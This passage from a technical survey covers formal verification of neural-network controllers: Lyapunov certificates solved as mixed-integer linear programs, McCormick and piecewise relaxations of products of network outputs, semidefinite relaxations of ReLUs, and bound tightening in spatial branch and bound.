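Subtracting $N_L(x^*)$ makes $L(x^*)=0$, but the network part alone would probably fail the positivity condition. The goal state most likely lies inside one of the network's linear pieces, and a non-constant linear function that is zero at a point is negative on one side of it. For example, if the network part is $0.3x$ near a goal at 0, adding $0.5|x|$ gives $0.8x$ for $x>0$ and $0.2|x|$ for $x<0$, both positive. Adding only $0.2|x|$ leaves $-0.1|x|$ for $x<0$, so $R$ has to be large enough.

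A quadratic term $x^\top Px$ is a common way to make a Lyapunov function positive, but it would bring in squares. The 1-norm is piecewise linear and needs one binary for each entry whose sign can vary. The limits on the control are also piecewise linear, since two ReLUs can clamp a value to an interval. The verifier then solves two problems over a box around the goal:

$$\max_x\ \epsilon_1|R(x-x^*)|_1-L(x),\qquad\qquad\max_x\ L(x_+)-(1-\epsilon_2)L(x).$$

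If both maxima are zero, the conditions hold throughout the box. The constants $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ turn strict inequalities into non-strict ones, and they add no products because they are fixed. Another mixed-integer linear program finds the lowest value of $L$ on the boundary of the box. The states with a lower value form a region from which the system, as modelled by the network, provably reaches the goal.

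Dai and colleagues (2021) tested the method on an inverted pendulum and on quadrotor drones moving in 2D or 3D. The table gives average times, on fairly small boxes, for the whole procedure, which alternates between solving the mixed-integer programs and retraining the networks. One training method adds each counterexample to the training data, and the other uses gradient descent to reduce the worst violation directly. The unit counts come from the published layer sizes and leave out the few binaries for the 1-norm and the clamp. They include the Lyapunov network twice because the decrease condition evaluates it at the current and the next state.

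| System | States | Hidden units in the decrease check | Adding counterexamples | Reducing the worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 46 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 72 | 948.3 s | 1,004.7 s |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 116 | no result after 5 days | 65.7 h |

Most of these figures are averages over ten runs, but the 3D quadrotor had only three. The 948.3-second average excludes two runs that timed out after six hours. Counting each as six hours would raise the average to about 5,080 seconds, so the two training methods were less evenly matched on the 2D quadrotor than the table suggests. Larger boxes took longer, up to three hours for the pendulum and a day for the 2D quadrotor.

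Even without products, a system with 12 states and networks of a few dozen units took days in 2021. Dai and colleagues (2021) call scalability the biggest challenge and the mixed-integer programs the bottleneck, because the number of binary variables grows linearly with the number of neurons.

Later work by Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2023), *Counterexample-guided computation of polyhedral Lyapunov functions for piecewise linear systems*, also keeps the certificate piecewise linear, but for continuous-time systems and without a neural network. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* later extended verification by MILP to a broader class of nonlinear dynamics. Dai and colleagues (2021) had found that their guaranteed regions could be small, because they fixed the Lyapunov function before looking for the region. Wang, Andersson and Tron (2024), in *Lyapunov Neural Network with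 Region of Attraction Search*, keep the ReLU networks and the MILP verifier and add a search for that region. Another later paper, *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, uses fast searches for counterexamples during training instead of mixed-integer solvers, which it describes as computationally demanding.

Avoiding products can increase the number of linear pieces needed. Consider a system in the plane that rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a factor of 0.9 at each step. The quadratic function $x_1^2+x_2^2$ falls at every step, but the 1-norm can rise. For example, it rises from 1 to 1.27 when the state $(1,0)$ moves to about $(0.64,0.64)$. A piecewise linear function can still prove stability if its level sets are closer to circles. Level sets shaped like a regular polygon with $k$ sides work for any rotation angle if the shrinking factor is below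 $\cos(\pi/k)$. Seven sides satisfy this condition for a factor of 0.9, but 23 are needed to satisfy it at 0.99 and 71 at 0.999. A lightly damped system can therefore need a Lyapunov network with many more ReLUs and their binary variables, where a quadratic function would need only a handful of products.

The design also requires piecewise linear dynamics. Dai and colleagues (2021) obtain these by training a network to imitate the real system, which leaves an approximation error that the proof does not cover. Their mixed-integer formulation is for discrete time, and in continuous time the kinks in the certificate would need separate treatment. Their network controller still reached the goal in 9,996 of 10,000 simulations of the 2D quadrotor with its original equations of motion. A standard linear controller, which did not account for the thrust limits, reached it in 8,078.

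Some certificates, such as the Q-network of Li and colleagues, are designed around the product. Replacing it with a piecewise linear function would make the verification an MILP but would bring back the difficulty with products of state and control that the design was meant to solve.

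## Encoding the product of two continuous network outputs

Some safety conditions contain a product of two continuous quantities that the engineer cannot remove by rewriting the condition. In the Q-network of Li and colleagues, the inner product $Z_1(x)\cdot Z_2(x,u)$ has eight terms of the form $w=ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are outputs of ReLU networks. The engineer can give this equation to a solver that accepts nonconvex quadratic constraints, as Li and colleagues do, or replace it with linear constraints that enclose it. Both methods use the same four inequalities, because Gurobi applies them internally to bound nonconvex quadratic constraints, as *New reformulations for 0-1 quadratic programming problem using quadratic nonconvex reformulation techniques* (2026) explains.

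### The four McCormick inequalities

Suppose that $\underline a\le a\le\overline a$ and $\underline b\le b\le\overline b$ on the whole input set. As with a binary factor, we expand the four products of bound differences and write $w$ for $ab$. This gives the McCormick relaxation, which Garth McCormick published in 1976. *Adaptive Methods for Multiobjective Unit Commitment* (2025) derives it the same way.

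| Product that cannot be negative | Resulting inequality |
|---|---|
| $(a-\underline a)(b-\underline b)$ | $w\ge\underline a\,b+\underline b\,a-\underline a\,\underline b$ |
| $(\overline a-a)(\overline b-b)$ | $w\ge\overline a\,b+\overline b\,a-\overline a\,\overline b$ |
| $(\overline a-a)(b-\underline b)$ | $w\le\overline a\,b+\underline b\,a-\overline a\,\underline b$ |
| $(a-\underline a)(\overline b-b)$ | $w\le\underline a\,b+\overline b\,a-\underline a\,\overline b$ |

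To find the largest error, measure how far each factor has moved through its range:

$$s=\frac{a-\underline a}{\overline a-\underline a},\qquad t=\frac{b-\underline b}{\overline b-\underline b},\qquad D=(\overline a-\underline a)(\overline b-\underline b).$$

The gap between $ab$ and the larger of the two lower bounds is $D\min\{st,\ (1-s)(1-t)\}$. The two terms in the minimum have product $s(1-s)\cdot t(1-t)$, which is at most $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac1{16}$, so the smaller term is at most $\tfrac14$. The same argument works for the upper bounds, where the terms are $s(1-t)$ and $(1-s)t$. The largest error on either side is therefore $D/4$, a quarter of the product of the widths of the ranges of $a$ and $b$, and it occurs when both factors are at the middle of their ranges.

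The error is zero when either factor is at one of its bounds, which is why the same inequalities are exact for a binary factor. The error also approaches zero as either range shrinks to a point, and *Constrained Pricing under Finite Mixtures of Logit* (2026) uses this in its search. But on wide ranges the relaxation can constrain the product very little. If $a$ and $b$ both range over $[-2,2]$, then at $a=b=0$ the inequalities allow any $w$ from $-4$ to $4$, which is the full range of the product. An inner product of eight such terms could be off by as much as 32.

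### An example where the product is the only difficulty

Let two one-unit networks compute $a=\mathrm{ReLU}(1+x)$ and $b=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ for $x$ in $[-1,1]$. The input of each unit is never negative on this interval, so both units are stable, with $a=1+x$ and $b=1-x$, and the program has no binary variables. The product $ab=1-x^2$ has a maximum of 1.

Both factors range over $[0,2]$, so the upper inequalities become $w\le2a$ and $w\le2b$. At $x=0$ they allow $w=2$, which is the relaxed maximum. The error is 1, the worst case under the formula $2\cdot2/4$. An engineer trying to prove $ab\le1.5$ would get $x=0$ with $w=2$ as an apparent counterexample, although the true product there is 1.

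The four inequalities allow the false point $(a,b,w)=(1,1,2)$ because they don't include the constraint $a+b=2$, which this network's outputs always satisfy. Beach, Burlacu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancements of Discretization Approaches for Non-Convex Mixed-Integer Quadratically Constraint Quadratic Programming*, note that the inequalities describe the convex hull of $w=ab$ over a rectangle, so no convex relaxation over the whole rectangle can be tighter. The false point is in this hull because it lies halfway between $(0,0,0)$ and $(2,2,4)$, which are correct products that the network cannot produce.

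One way to use the relation $a+b=2$ is to multiply it by $a$, which gives $a^2+ab=2a$. The parabola $a^2$ lies on or above its tangent at $a=1$, so $a^2\ge2a-1$. Substituting this gives $ab\le1$, the exact answer. Solvers can generate inequalities of this kind, known as RLT (reformulation-linearisation technique) cuts. Splitting the range of $x$ at 0 and recomputing the bounds also closes the gap here.

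### What a relaxed answer proves

Every true triple $(a,b,ab)$ satisfies the four inequalities, as long as the bounds on $a$ and $b$ are valid, so any real counterexample is also a solution of the relaxed program. If that program has no solution, this proves that no counterexample exists. If it has a solution, the engineer must run the network on the returned input. If the input does not violate the original condition, it is a false counterexample, and the engineer must tighten the encoding before continuing the search. A sensible choice is to refine the product whose relaxed value $w$ is furthest from $ab$ at the returned point. Beach and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which refining nonlinear terms adaptively, instead of making every term precise from the start, greatly reduced solve times.

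*When MILP Beats QP* (2026) replaces the product of two bounded variables, $a$ and $b$, with a continuous piecewise linear function, $g(a,b)$, whose pieces are triangles or squares. Because $g$ only approximates the product, setting the product variable $w$ equal to $g(a,b)$ doesn't guarantee soundness. If the engineer can show that the error is at most $\epsilon$, requiring $g(a,b)-\epsilon\le w\le g(a,b)+\epsilon$ instead makes the encoding sound.

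Often only one side of the enclosure is needed. A counterexample to $ab\le c$ must have a product greater than $c$, so only the upper inequalities can rule one out. The engineer can drop the two lower inequalities without changing the verdict, provided $w$ appears nowhere else. In the example, the lower inequalities give $w\ge0$, and 0 is the true minimum of $ab$, so one linear program proves $ab\ge0$ even though the same encoding fails to prove $ab\le1.5$.

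A counterexample to the forward invariance of a Q-network has $Q(x,u)\le0$ at the current state and $Q(x',u')>0$ at the next state, where $u'$ is the policy's control. The encoding needs only the lower inequalities for products in $Q(x,u)$ and only the upper inequalities for products in $Q(x',u')$. If a product has a negative coefficient, it needs the opposite inequalities. Dropping two linear inequalities saves little, but some of the tighter encodings can drop binary variables for the same reason.

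### Dividing the range of one factor

Piecewise McCormick divides the range of $a$ into $N$ equal pieces and applies the four inequalities on whichever piece contains $a$. Let the breakpoints be $c_0<c_1<\dots<c_N$, and let the binary $\eta_n$ be 1 if $a$ is in the piece $[c_{n-1},c_n]$. Exactly one $\eta_n$ is 1. The engineer then writes the McCormick inequalities with

$$\underline a\ \text{replaced by}\ \sum_n\eta_nc_{n-1},\qquad\overline a\ \text{replaced by}\ \sum_n\eta_nc_n,$$

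and also requires $a$ to lie between these two values. The new inequalities contain products $\eta_nb$ of a binary and a bounded quantity, which have an exact linear form. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) carries out both steps for the products in a decision-making problem. Each piece is $N$ times narrower than the original range, so the largest error falls from $D/4$ to $D/(4N)$.

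In the example, the true maximum of $ab$ is 1. Dividing the range of $a$ and leaving $b$ in $[0,2]$ gives the following bounds on that maximum.

| Pieces | Bound after the search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.333 |
| 4 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 1.111 |
| 16 | 1.059 |

Two pieces are enough to prove $ab\le1.5$, but proving $ab\le1.05$ would take more than 16. These figures apply once the solver has branched on the binary variables $\eta_n$. At the root of the search, where the $\eta_n$ can still be fractional, the bound is 2 however many pieces there are. This is because the points $(0,0,0)$ and $(2,2,4)$ satisfy any valid encoding of the product, so its linear relaxation must also contain their midpoint, $(1,1,2)$.

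The obvious encoding uses one binary for each of the $N$ pieces. *Hierarchical Contact-Rich Trajectory Optimization for Multi-Modal Manipulation using Tight Convex Relaxations* (2025) reduces this to about $\log_2N$ by giving each piece a binary code, so that two binaries distinguish four pieces. Over each piece, the McCormick inequalities describe a tetrahedron whose corners lie on the surface $w=ab$. *Global Optimization Algorithm for Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programs with Trigonometric Functions* (2025) instead puts these tetrahedra in order and uses $N-1$ binaries, each of which indicates whether the solution lies beyond a given tetrahedron.

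Binary expansion gets the same logarithmic saving from the digits of the number itself. First rescale $a$ to $[0,1]$, which adds only linear terms. Then write it with $L$ binary digits and a remainder, and multiply by $b$:

$$a=\sum_{j=1}^L2^{-j}\beta_j+r,\qquad ab=\sum_{j=1}^L2^{-j}\beta_jb+rb,\qquad\beta_j\in\{0,1\},\quad0\le r\le2^{-L}.$$

Every product $\beta_jb$ has an exact linear form, so only $rb$ needs the McCormick relaxation. The range of $r$ is $2^L$ times narrower than that of $a$, so the largest error in the original units is $D/2^{L+2}$. With $L=2$, the bound in the example is 1.2, the same as with four pieces. Pedro Castro introduced the technique in 2015 with decimal digits, and Beach and colleagues (2023) use the binary version. They also prove that equal spacing, which the digits produce automatically, minimises the average error for a given number of pieces.

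Their own contribution is to expand both factors, so that the only inexact term is the product of two small remainders. With $L$ digits for each factor, the largest error is $D/4^{L+1}$. This saves no binary variables for an isolated product, because $2L$ digits on one factor give the same accuracy. It helps when variables occur in many products, as in a quadratic Lyapunov function $x^\top Px$ with a full matrix $P$. Expanding one factor of each product there already requires discretising every variable, so expanding both adds no binary variables and squares the factor by which the error shrinks. In the inner product $Z_1(x)\cdot Z_2(x,u)$, however, each network output occurs in just one product, so expanding both factors has no such advantage.

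The Q-network of Li and colleagues has two branches, each with two hidden layers of 32 units, for a total of 128 hidden ReLUs. Suppose, for illustration, that all sixteen outputs range over $[-2,2]$. Bringing the total error of the eight products below 0.01 then takes 12 digits per product, or 96 additional binaries, and leaves an error of at most 0.0078. With one binary per piece, the same target would take 3,200 pieces per product, or 25,600 binaries in all. If the certificate holds with a wide margin, far fewer digits are enough.

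### Rewriting the product as squares

A product is also a difference of two squares:

$$ab=p^2-q^2,\qquad p=\frac{a+b}2,\qquad q=\frac{a-b}2.$$

This form helps because each remaining nonlinear term depends on only one variable. If a counterexample needs $ab$ to be large, the encoding must bound $p^2$ from above and $q^2$ from below. Tangents to a parabola lie below it, so linear inequalities can bound $q^2$ as closely as desired without binary variables. The upper bound on $p^2$ is nonconvex, and chords between successive breakpoints provide it.

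Beach, Burlacu and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancements of Discretization Approaches for Non-Convex Mixed-Integer Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming*, use a compact way to encode the chords. For $p$ in $[0,1]$, let $G(p)=\min\{2p,2(1-p)\}$, a single triangular tooth, and let $G^j$ be $G$ applied $j$ times. Then

$$F_L(p)=p-\sum_{j=1}^L4^{-j}G^j(p)$$

joins $2^L+1$ equally spaced points on the parabola and needs only $L$ binaries. For example, with $L=2$ and $p=0.3$, the two teeth are 0.6 and 0.8, so $F_2(p)=0.3-0.15-0.05=0.10$, compared with $p^2=0.09$. The function never falls below $p^2$ and exceeds it by at most $1/4^{L+1}$. A tooth is also a small ReLU computation, $G(p)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p-\tfrac12)$ on this interval, so a program that already encodes ReLU networks can reuse the same code.

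When the ranges of $a$ and $b$ have equal width and only one bound on the product matters, this encoding with six binaries is as accurate as binary expansion with twelve, apart from the tangent error. However, its starting relaxation can be weaker. For example, if $a$ and $b$ range over $[0,1]$, then at $a=0$, $b=\tfrac12$ the McCormick inequalities force $w=0$, but a single chord for $p^2$ allows $w$ up to $3/16$ even if $q^2$ is exact. Adding the McCormick inequalities to the program fixes this.

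The bounds on $p$ also matter. In the running example, $p$ is always 1. If the engineer computes this from the network, the encoding of $p^2$ is exact and a tangent at $q=0$ gives the true maximum of 1. If the engineer instead adds the separate ranges of $a$ and $b$, $p$ appears to range over $[0,2]$ and the bound is again 2.

Problems in which each variable occurs in many products would need new squares for every pair. Beach and colleagues (2022) avoid this with a hybrid of two other identities:

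$$ab=\tfrac12\big((a+b)^2-a^2-b^2\big),\qquad ab=\tfrac12\big(a^2+b^2-(a-b)^2\big).$$

The hybrid takes the lower bound on $ab$ from the first identity and the upper bound from the second. The squares of sums and differences then need only lower bounds, which require no binaries. Only $a^2$ and $b^2$ need upper bounds, so the number of binaries grows with the number of variables rather than the number of pairs.

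### Choosing an encoding

The remaining options keep the product exact. Adding the constraint $w=ab$ makes the program a nonconvex MIQCP. If the negated condition contains only one quadratic inequality, the engineer can instead move the quadratic expression into the objective, which gives a nonconvex MIQP. For example, to check that $Q(x,u)\le0$ implies $h(x)\le0$ for a piecewise linear $h$, the solver minimises $Z_1(x)\cdot Z_2(x,u)$ over pairs with $h(x)\ge0$, and a positive minimum proves the implication. Forward invariance contains two inequalities on $Q$, so at least one must remain a constraint.

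In the table, $L$ is the number of digits or teeth, and $W$ is the width of the range of $p$.

| Encoding | Largest error in $ab$ | Main variables added per product | Solver needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCormick alone | $D/4$ | $w$ | MILP |
| Piecewise McCormick | $D/(4N)$ | $N$ binaries, or about $\log_2N$ with codes | MILP |
| Binary expansion of one factor | $D/2^{L+2}$ | $L$ binaries | MILP |
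| Binary expansion of both factors | $D/4^{L+1}$ | $2L$ binaries | MILP |
| Difference of squares, one side | $W^2/4^{L+1}$ plus tangent error | $L$ binaries | MILP |
| Explicit constraint | solver tolerance | $w$ | nonconvex MIQCP |
| Product in the objective | solver tolerance | none | nonconvex MIQP |

Linearising everything may reduce solving time. *Topological Quantum Compilation Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2025) observes that quadratically constrained programs usually take longer than MILPs, partly because solvers have stronger cuts for linear problems and can re-solve them more easily after each branching step. This argument is weaker for the products here, because a solver that replaces each product with McCormick inequalities also works with linear relaxations.

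Beach and colleagues (2023) got better results from Gurobi's own treatment of explicit quadratic constraints than from their encodings. They tested both on 60 problems, 20 from electrical power networks and the rest from two collections of quadratic programs, with a limit of eight hours per run. At the finest setting, six digits, their best encodings each produced the tightest bound on somewhat more than half of the problems, while Gurobi on the original problem did so on roughly 90%. Among the problems that at least one method solved, Gurobi on the original problem was also about 80 times faster on average than the best double expansion.

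Much of Gurobi's advantage came from cuts that depend on recognising the quadratic structure, which the linear encodings hide. The RLT cut that solved the $(1+x)(1-x)$ example is one of these. With cuts off for both methods, Gurobi was only about nine times faster, and at one digit the linear encoding was faster. Gurobi was sometimes slower even with cuts on. The tightened double expansion, together with a local solver, took less than five minutes to solve one problem that Gurobi had not finished after eight hours.

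This evidence is from 2023 and Gurobi 9.5.1, and the 60 problems did not include neural network verification, where ReLUs add many binaries. It still supports starting with the explicit constraint if a suitable solver is available. A linear encoding is worth trying when that solver stalls, when only a few digits are needed, or when the engineer has only an MILP solver.

More recent work keeps the product quadratic but changes its form before the solver relaxes it. *Enhancing Quadratic Programming Solvers via Quadratic Nonconvex Reformulation* (2025) reports that one such method, for nonconvex quadratic programs, reduced Gurobi's run time on every problem in a group of ten and nearly halved the average run time. Without the reformulation, Gurobi's bound at the root was zero on all ten problems. With it, the bound covered between 60.5% and 99.9% of the distance from zero to the optimum and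 equalled the bound from a semidefinite relaxation on every problem.

### Writing the ReLU as a quadratic constraint too

Semidefinite relaxations can also handle the network itself. So far the ReLU has been piecewise linear and the product a separate difficulty. The alternative is to make both quadratic. A ReLU with input $p$ and output $y$ satisfies

$$y\ge0,\qquad y-p\ge0,\qquad y(y-p)=0.$$

The last equation is a complementarity condition, like those of an embedded optimiser. Together with the two inequalities, it describes the ReLU exactly without a binary variable, but the difficulty now comes from this equation being quadratic.

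Let $v$ be the vector containing the number 1, the inputs and the neuron outputs, and let $Z=vv^\top$ be the matrix of their pairwise products. Every quadratic expression in the original variables is linear in $Z$. Each network output is a linear combination of entries of $v$, so the product of two outputs is a linear combination of entries of $Z$ and needs no special encoding. The only nonconvex constraint is $Z=vv^\top$.

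A semidefinite program relaxes this to the requirement that $Z$ be positive semidefinite, which makes the problem convex. In the running example, $v=(1,x)$ and the matrix has entries 1, $x$ and $X$, where $X$ stands for $x^2$. It is positive semidefinite only if $X\ge x^2$, so $ab=1-X\le1-x^2\le1$. The relaxed maximum is exactly 1 without any branching, whereas the McCormick inequalities gave 2.

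The semidefinite relaxation is not always exact. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) strengthens it by representing each ReLU with two nonnegative variables, $y$ and $y-p$. Products of nonnegative variables cannot be negative, so the paper also requires the corresponding entries of $Z$ to be nonnegative. A matrix that is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries is called doubly non-negative. Requiring that $Z=BB^\top$ for some matrix $B$ without negative entries is stricter still and makes the formulation exact, but testing whether a given matrix meets this condition is NP-hard.

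All these relaxations enlarge the set of possibilities, so a bound from any of them is sound. However, $Z$ has one row for each variable, so its number of entries grows with the square of the network's size. To reduce the size, Zhang and colleagues write $Z=YY^\top$, where $Y$ has only two columns. This leaves far fewer unknowns but makes the problem nonconvex again. A local solver may stop at a point that is not the true optimum, and its value is then not a valid bound, so they add a second computation that searches for a certificate of global optimality.

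Zhang and colleagues tested the method on small networks with random weights, two inputs and a linear safety property, and computed the exact answers with an MILP solver. On networks with one hidden layer of ten units, the two-column method found the exact optimum for 95% of the queries, and the certificate correctly identified each of these cases. On wider and deeper networks, the full doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two instances, and the two-column version found the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of queries, depending on the network's shape. The ordinary semidefinite bounds became looser as the networks grew. They leave open whether the relaxation stays this accurate on larger, trained networks.

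*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) reports results on ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark of trained aircraft collision-avoidance networks with six hidden layers and five outputs. The basic version of the method is a semidefinite program with the exact quadratic description of each ReLU. A stronger version adds constraints that link ReLUs in groups of up to ten, and the strongest also tightens the bounds on each layer in turn. The table compares these versions with the verification tools NNV, CORA and α-CROWN by the average width of the range each method computes for the first output, where narrower is better. The paper reports the semidefinite solve times per bound, so the table multiplies them by ten to cover an upper and a lower bound on each of the five outputs.

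| Method | Width of first output's range | Time per network |
|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite, strongest | 93.1 | 2,580 s, plus the tightening step |
| Semidefinite, grouped ReLUs | 128.2 | 2,390 s |
| Semidefinite, basic | 182.2 | 83 s |
| NNV | 332.0 | 5.9 s |
| α-CROWN | 373.3 | 3.1 s |
| CORA | 5,241.5 | 0.16 s |

The strongest version gave ranges about a quarter as wide as those of α-CROWN but took more than 800 times as long. The comparison covers only single-pass bounds. Khalife and colleagues acknowledge that a complete verifier, which splits the problem into cases, can reach tighter or even exact ranges given enough time. With some splitting of the input set, their method proved three standard safety properties for every ACAS Xu network to which the properties apply. They also found a use for the semidefinite bounds that takes less computation. Passing the tightened neuron bounds to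 α-CROWN made its output ranges about 33% narrower.

Both papers verify linear conditions on the outputs, so neither shows how well these relaxations work when the condition itself multiplies two outputs. Adding such a product is mathematically simple, but the relaxation may be too large to solve directly. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, they ran out of memory on a toy network with eleven hidden layers of eleven units. That network has 121 hidden units, slightly fewer than the 128 in Li and colleagues' Q-network. The two-column method avoids this memory limit when computing a bound, but Zhang and colleagues' implementation still solves a full-size semidefinite program to find its certificate.

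## What makes the solver slow, and what speeds it up

When a program contains the product $w=ab$, fixing every binary variable no longer makes it linear. The solver must also divide the ranges of continuous variables, and its running time depends largely on how many pieces it needs. Most ways to speed it up reduce that number by giving the solver narrower bounds. The engineer can compute these bounds before the search, or train the network so that they are narrow from the start.

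### Spatial branch and bound, step by step

Spatial branch and bound works through a list of boxes. Each box specifies a range for every continuous variable and records which binaries are already fixed. When the solver is looking for the largest violation of a condition, it processes each box as follows.

1. Relax the problem. Unfixed binaries may take any value in $[0,1]$, and the McCormick inequalities for the current ranges replace each product.
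2. Solve the resulting linear program. Its maximum is an upper bound on every true value in the box.
3. Discard the box if the linear program has no solution or if its bound is too low for a violation.
4. Otherwise, choose a variable and split the box in two. A binary is 0 in one half and 1 in the other. A continuous variable also needs a split point.
5. Tighten the ranges of the other variables in each half, and return to step 1.

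If the list becomes empty, the condition holds. If a relaxed solution also satisfies the original constraints, the solver has found a counterexample.

To prove that $ab\le1.5$ for the earlier networks $a=1+x$ and $b=1-x$ on $[-1,1]$, the solver starts with a linear program, which gives a bound of 2, at $a=b=1$. There are no binaries, so it has to split a continuous variable. It can split $a$ at 1, which is the same as splitting $x$ at 0. In the half where $a\ge1$, we have $x\ge0$ and therefore $b\le1$. With $a$ in $[1,2]$ and $b$ in $[0,1]$, one of the McCormick inequalities becomes $w\le a+b-1=1$. The other half is symmetrical, so the bound is 1 in both halves. This is below 1.5, so the solver discards both and the proof is complete.

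Without the tightening step, the solver would split $a$ but leave $b$ in $[0,2]$, and the bound would fall only to 1.333, as it did for the piecewise encoding with two pieces.

By contrast, the solver can close the gap for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ on the same interval with one binary split, without splitting a continuous range. The true product is zero because at least one factor is always zero. Before any split, the big-M constraints allow $a\le(1+x)/2$ and $b\le(1-x)/2$, and the McCormick inequalities allow $w$ up to the smaller of $a$ and $b$, so the bound is 0.5, at $x=0$. If the solver fixes the binary of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ to 0, then $a=0$ and $w=0$. If it fixes the binary to 1, then $x\ge0$, so the input of the other ReLU is never positive and $b=0$, which also gives $w=0$. This second case again depends on tightening. If the solver did not recompute the bounds on $-x$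 after restricting $x$ to $x\ge0$, the bound would still be $1/3$.

Most verification problems combine the two situations. Fixing binaries makes each network output a linear function of the input, and some products then become zero or linear. The remaining products are quadratic in the input, and the solver may have to split the ranges of continuous variables to bound them. *Solving Sparse Mixed-Integer Quadratic Problems* describes an algorithm that splits only on binaries and handles the continuous variables with a convex relaxation, but it notes that nonconvex programs generally require splits on continuous variables too. For $(1+x)(1-x)$, which has no binaries, a binary-only search would have nothing to split, so the accuracy of its answer would depend entirely on the relaxation.

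### Why the search may end only to a tolerance

When the conditions are piecewise linear, there are finitely many on/off patterns, and fixing any one of them leaves a linear program. If the coefficients are rational and a solution exists, a rational solution exists. A solver with exact arithmetic could therefore finish with an exact answer, although it might take a very long time.

Products remove this guarantee. For example, if both factors are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on $[0,2]$ and their product must equal 2, the only solution is $x=\sqrt2$, which is irrational. A solver that stores numbers with finitely many digits can only return a nearby point where the equation holds approximately.

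The bound can also approach the true maximum without reaching it. On an interval $[-p,q]$ that contains 0, the two upper McCormick inequalities for $(1+x)(1-x)$ become

$$w\le1+p^2+2px,\qquad w\le1+q^2-2qx.$$

On an interval $[-p, q]$ containing 0, the relaxation bounds $1-x^2$ from above by its tangents at the two ends. The tangents meet at a height of $1+pq$, which is the relaxed maximum. Splitting at exactly 0 makes $p$ or $q$ zero in each half and gives the true maximum, 1. If the solver instead splits $[-1, 1]$ at 0.1 and then keeps halving the interval that contains 0, the bounds are 1.1, 1.045, 1.0175 and so on. The bound always stays above 1 because no later split point is exactly 0.

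This search proves $ab\le1.001$ after finitely many splits but never proves $ab\le1$. Solvers therefore have to stop at a tolerance, and a condition that holds with a margin is easier to verify than one that holds with equality somewhere. *A graphical framework for global optimization of mixed-integer nonlinear programs (2024)* gives a convergence result for any way of splitting a problem into rectangular boxes that is exhaustive, meaning that the boxes shrink towards a point along every infinite sequence of splits. This kind of convergence does not limit the number of boxes.

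### What drives the cost

Each unstable neuron can double the number of on/off patterns. When the safety condition contains products, each pattern leaves a nonconvex quadratic program that may need further splits.

The errors from relaxing each product can add up. If $n$ products have factors with the same ranges, the relaxed value of their sum can be off by as much as $nD/4$, where $D$ is the product of the widths of the two factors' ranges. The combined error from the eight products in the Q-network of Li and colleagues can therefore hide a violation that the error from a single product would not.

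The widths themselves have a stronger effect, since halving both ranges divides the largest error by four.

The solver's speed also depends on whether the two factors share inputs. Suppose $a=1+x$ and $b=1-y$, where $x$ and $y$ vary independently in $[-1,1]$. Both factors can equal 2 at once, so the product's true maximum is 4. This matches the McCormick bound, so the solver doesn't need to split. In $(1+x)(1-x)$ the factors have the same ranges but share an input, and the relaxed maximum is 2, twice the true maximum.

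Shared inputs also help because a split on $x$ narrows both factors of a product, and in a network with many products it may narrow all of them. If each of $d$ inputs is cut into $N$ pieces, there are $N^d$ boxes, however many products the condition contains. A certificate with two states and eight products can therefore be easier to verify than one with twelve states and one product. But a solver may instead split the variables that appear in the products, and it then relies on the tightening step to carry the new bounds back to the inputs and on to the other products.

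Loose bounds do damage in two places. To see this in the product $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, suppose the engineer enters $[-M,M]$ as the input range of both ReLUs instead of $[-1,1]$. The big-M constraints then allow both outputs to be $M/2$ at $x=0$. The outputs appear to range over $[0,M]$, so the McCormick inequalities become $w\le Ma$ and $w\le Mb$. The bound before any split is

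$$M\cdot\frac M2=\frac{M^2}2.$$

The error is 0.5 for $M=1$, 2 for $M=2$ and 50 for $M=10$. It grows with $M^2$ because the ReLU encoding and the product encoding each contribute a factor of $M$. If the condition were linear in these outputs, the error would grow only in proportion to $M$.

### Ways to tighten the bounds

The quickest way to bound each neuron is interval bound propagation, which uses only the ranges of the neurons in the previous layer. It ignores the relations between neurons, so its bounds can be loose. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $|x|$ and never exceeds 1 on $[-1,1]$, but adding the two ranges gives an upper bound of 2.

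Linear bound propagation uses linear expressions in $x$ as bounds, instead of numbers. Here it uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le(1+x)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\le(1-x)/2$, and when it adds them, $x$ cancels and the bound is 1. CROWN is a widely used algorithm of this type, and α-CROWN improves it by adjusting the slopes of the lower bounds with gradient descent.

Optimisation-based bound tightening finds the range of a neuron's input by minimising and then maximising that input, subject to the constraints of the earlier layers. If the binary variables stay binary, the range is exact, but this requires solving two MILPs for every neuron. If they may be fractional, each problem is a linear program and the range is usually wider. A layer-wise version includes only one layer at a time, which makes each problem smaller.

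A ReLU encoding tighter than big-M makes the linear programs more useful. Sosnin and Tsay use a partitioned formulation, which divides the weighted sum entering a neuron into $P$ partial sums and bounds each separately. The program holds two copies of each partial sum, one for when the neuron is on and one for when it is off. With $P=1$ the relaxation is the same as big-M, and with one part per input it is the tightest convex relaxation of a single neuron. Larger values of $P$ add variables and constraints.

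For example, let $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ with both inputs in $[-1,1]$. At $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$ the true output is 0, but the big-M relaxation allows $y=1$ because it uses only the sum's value, 0, and its range, $[-2,2]$. Treating the inputs separately rules this out. If the binary is $\delta$, the "on" copy of $x_1$ is at most $\delta$ and the "off" copy is at most $1-\delta$. The two copies must add up to 1, so the "on" copy is exactly $\delta$. Likewise, the "on" copy of $x_2$ is $-\delta$. The output is the sum of the "on" copies, which is 0 for every $\delta$.

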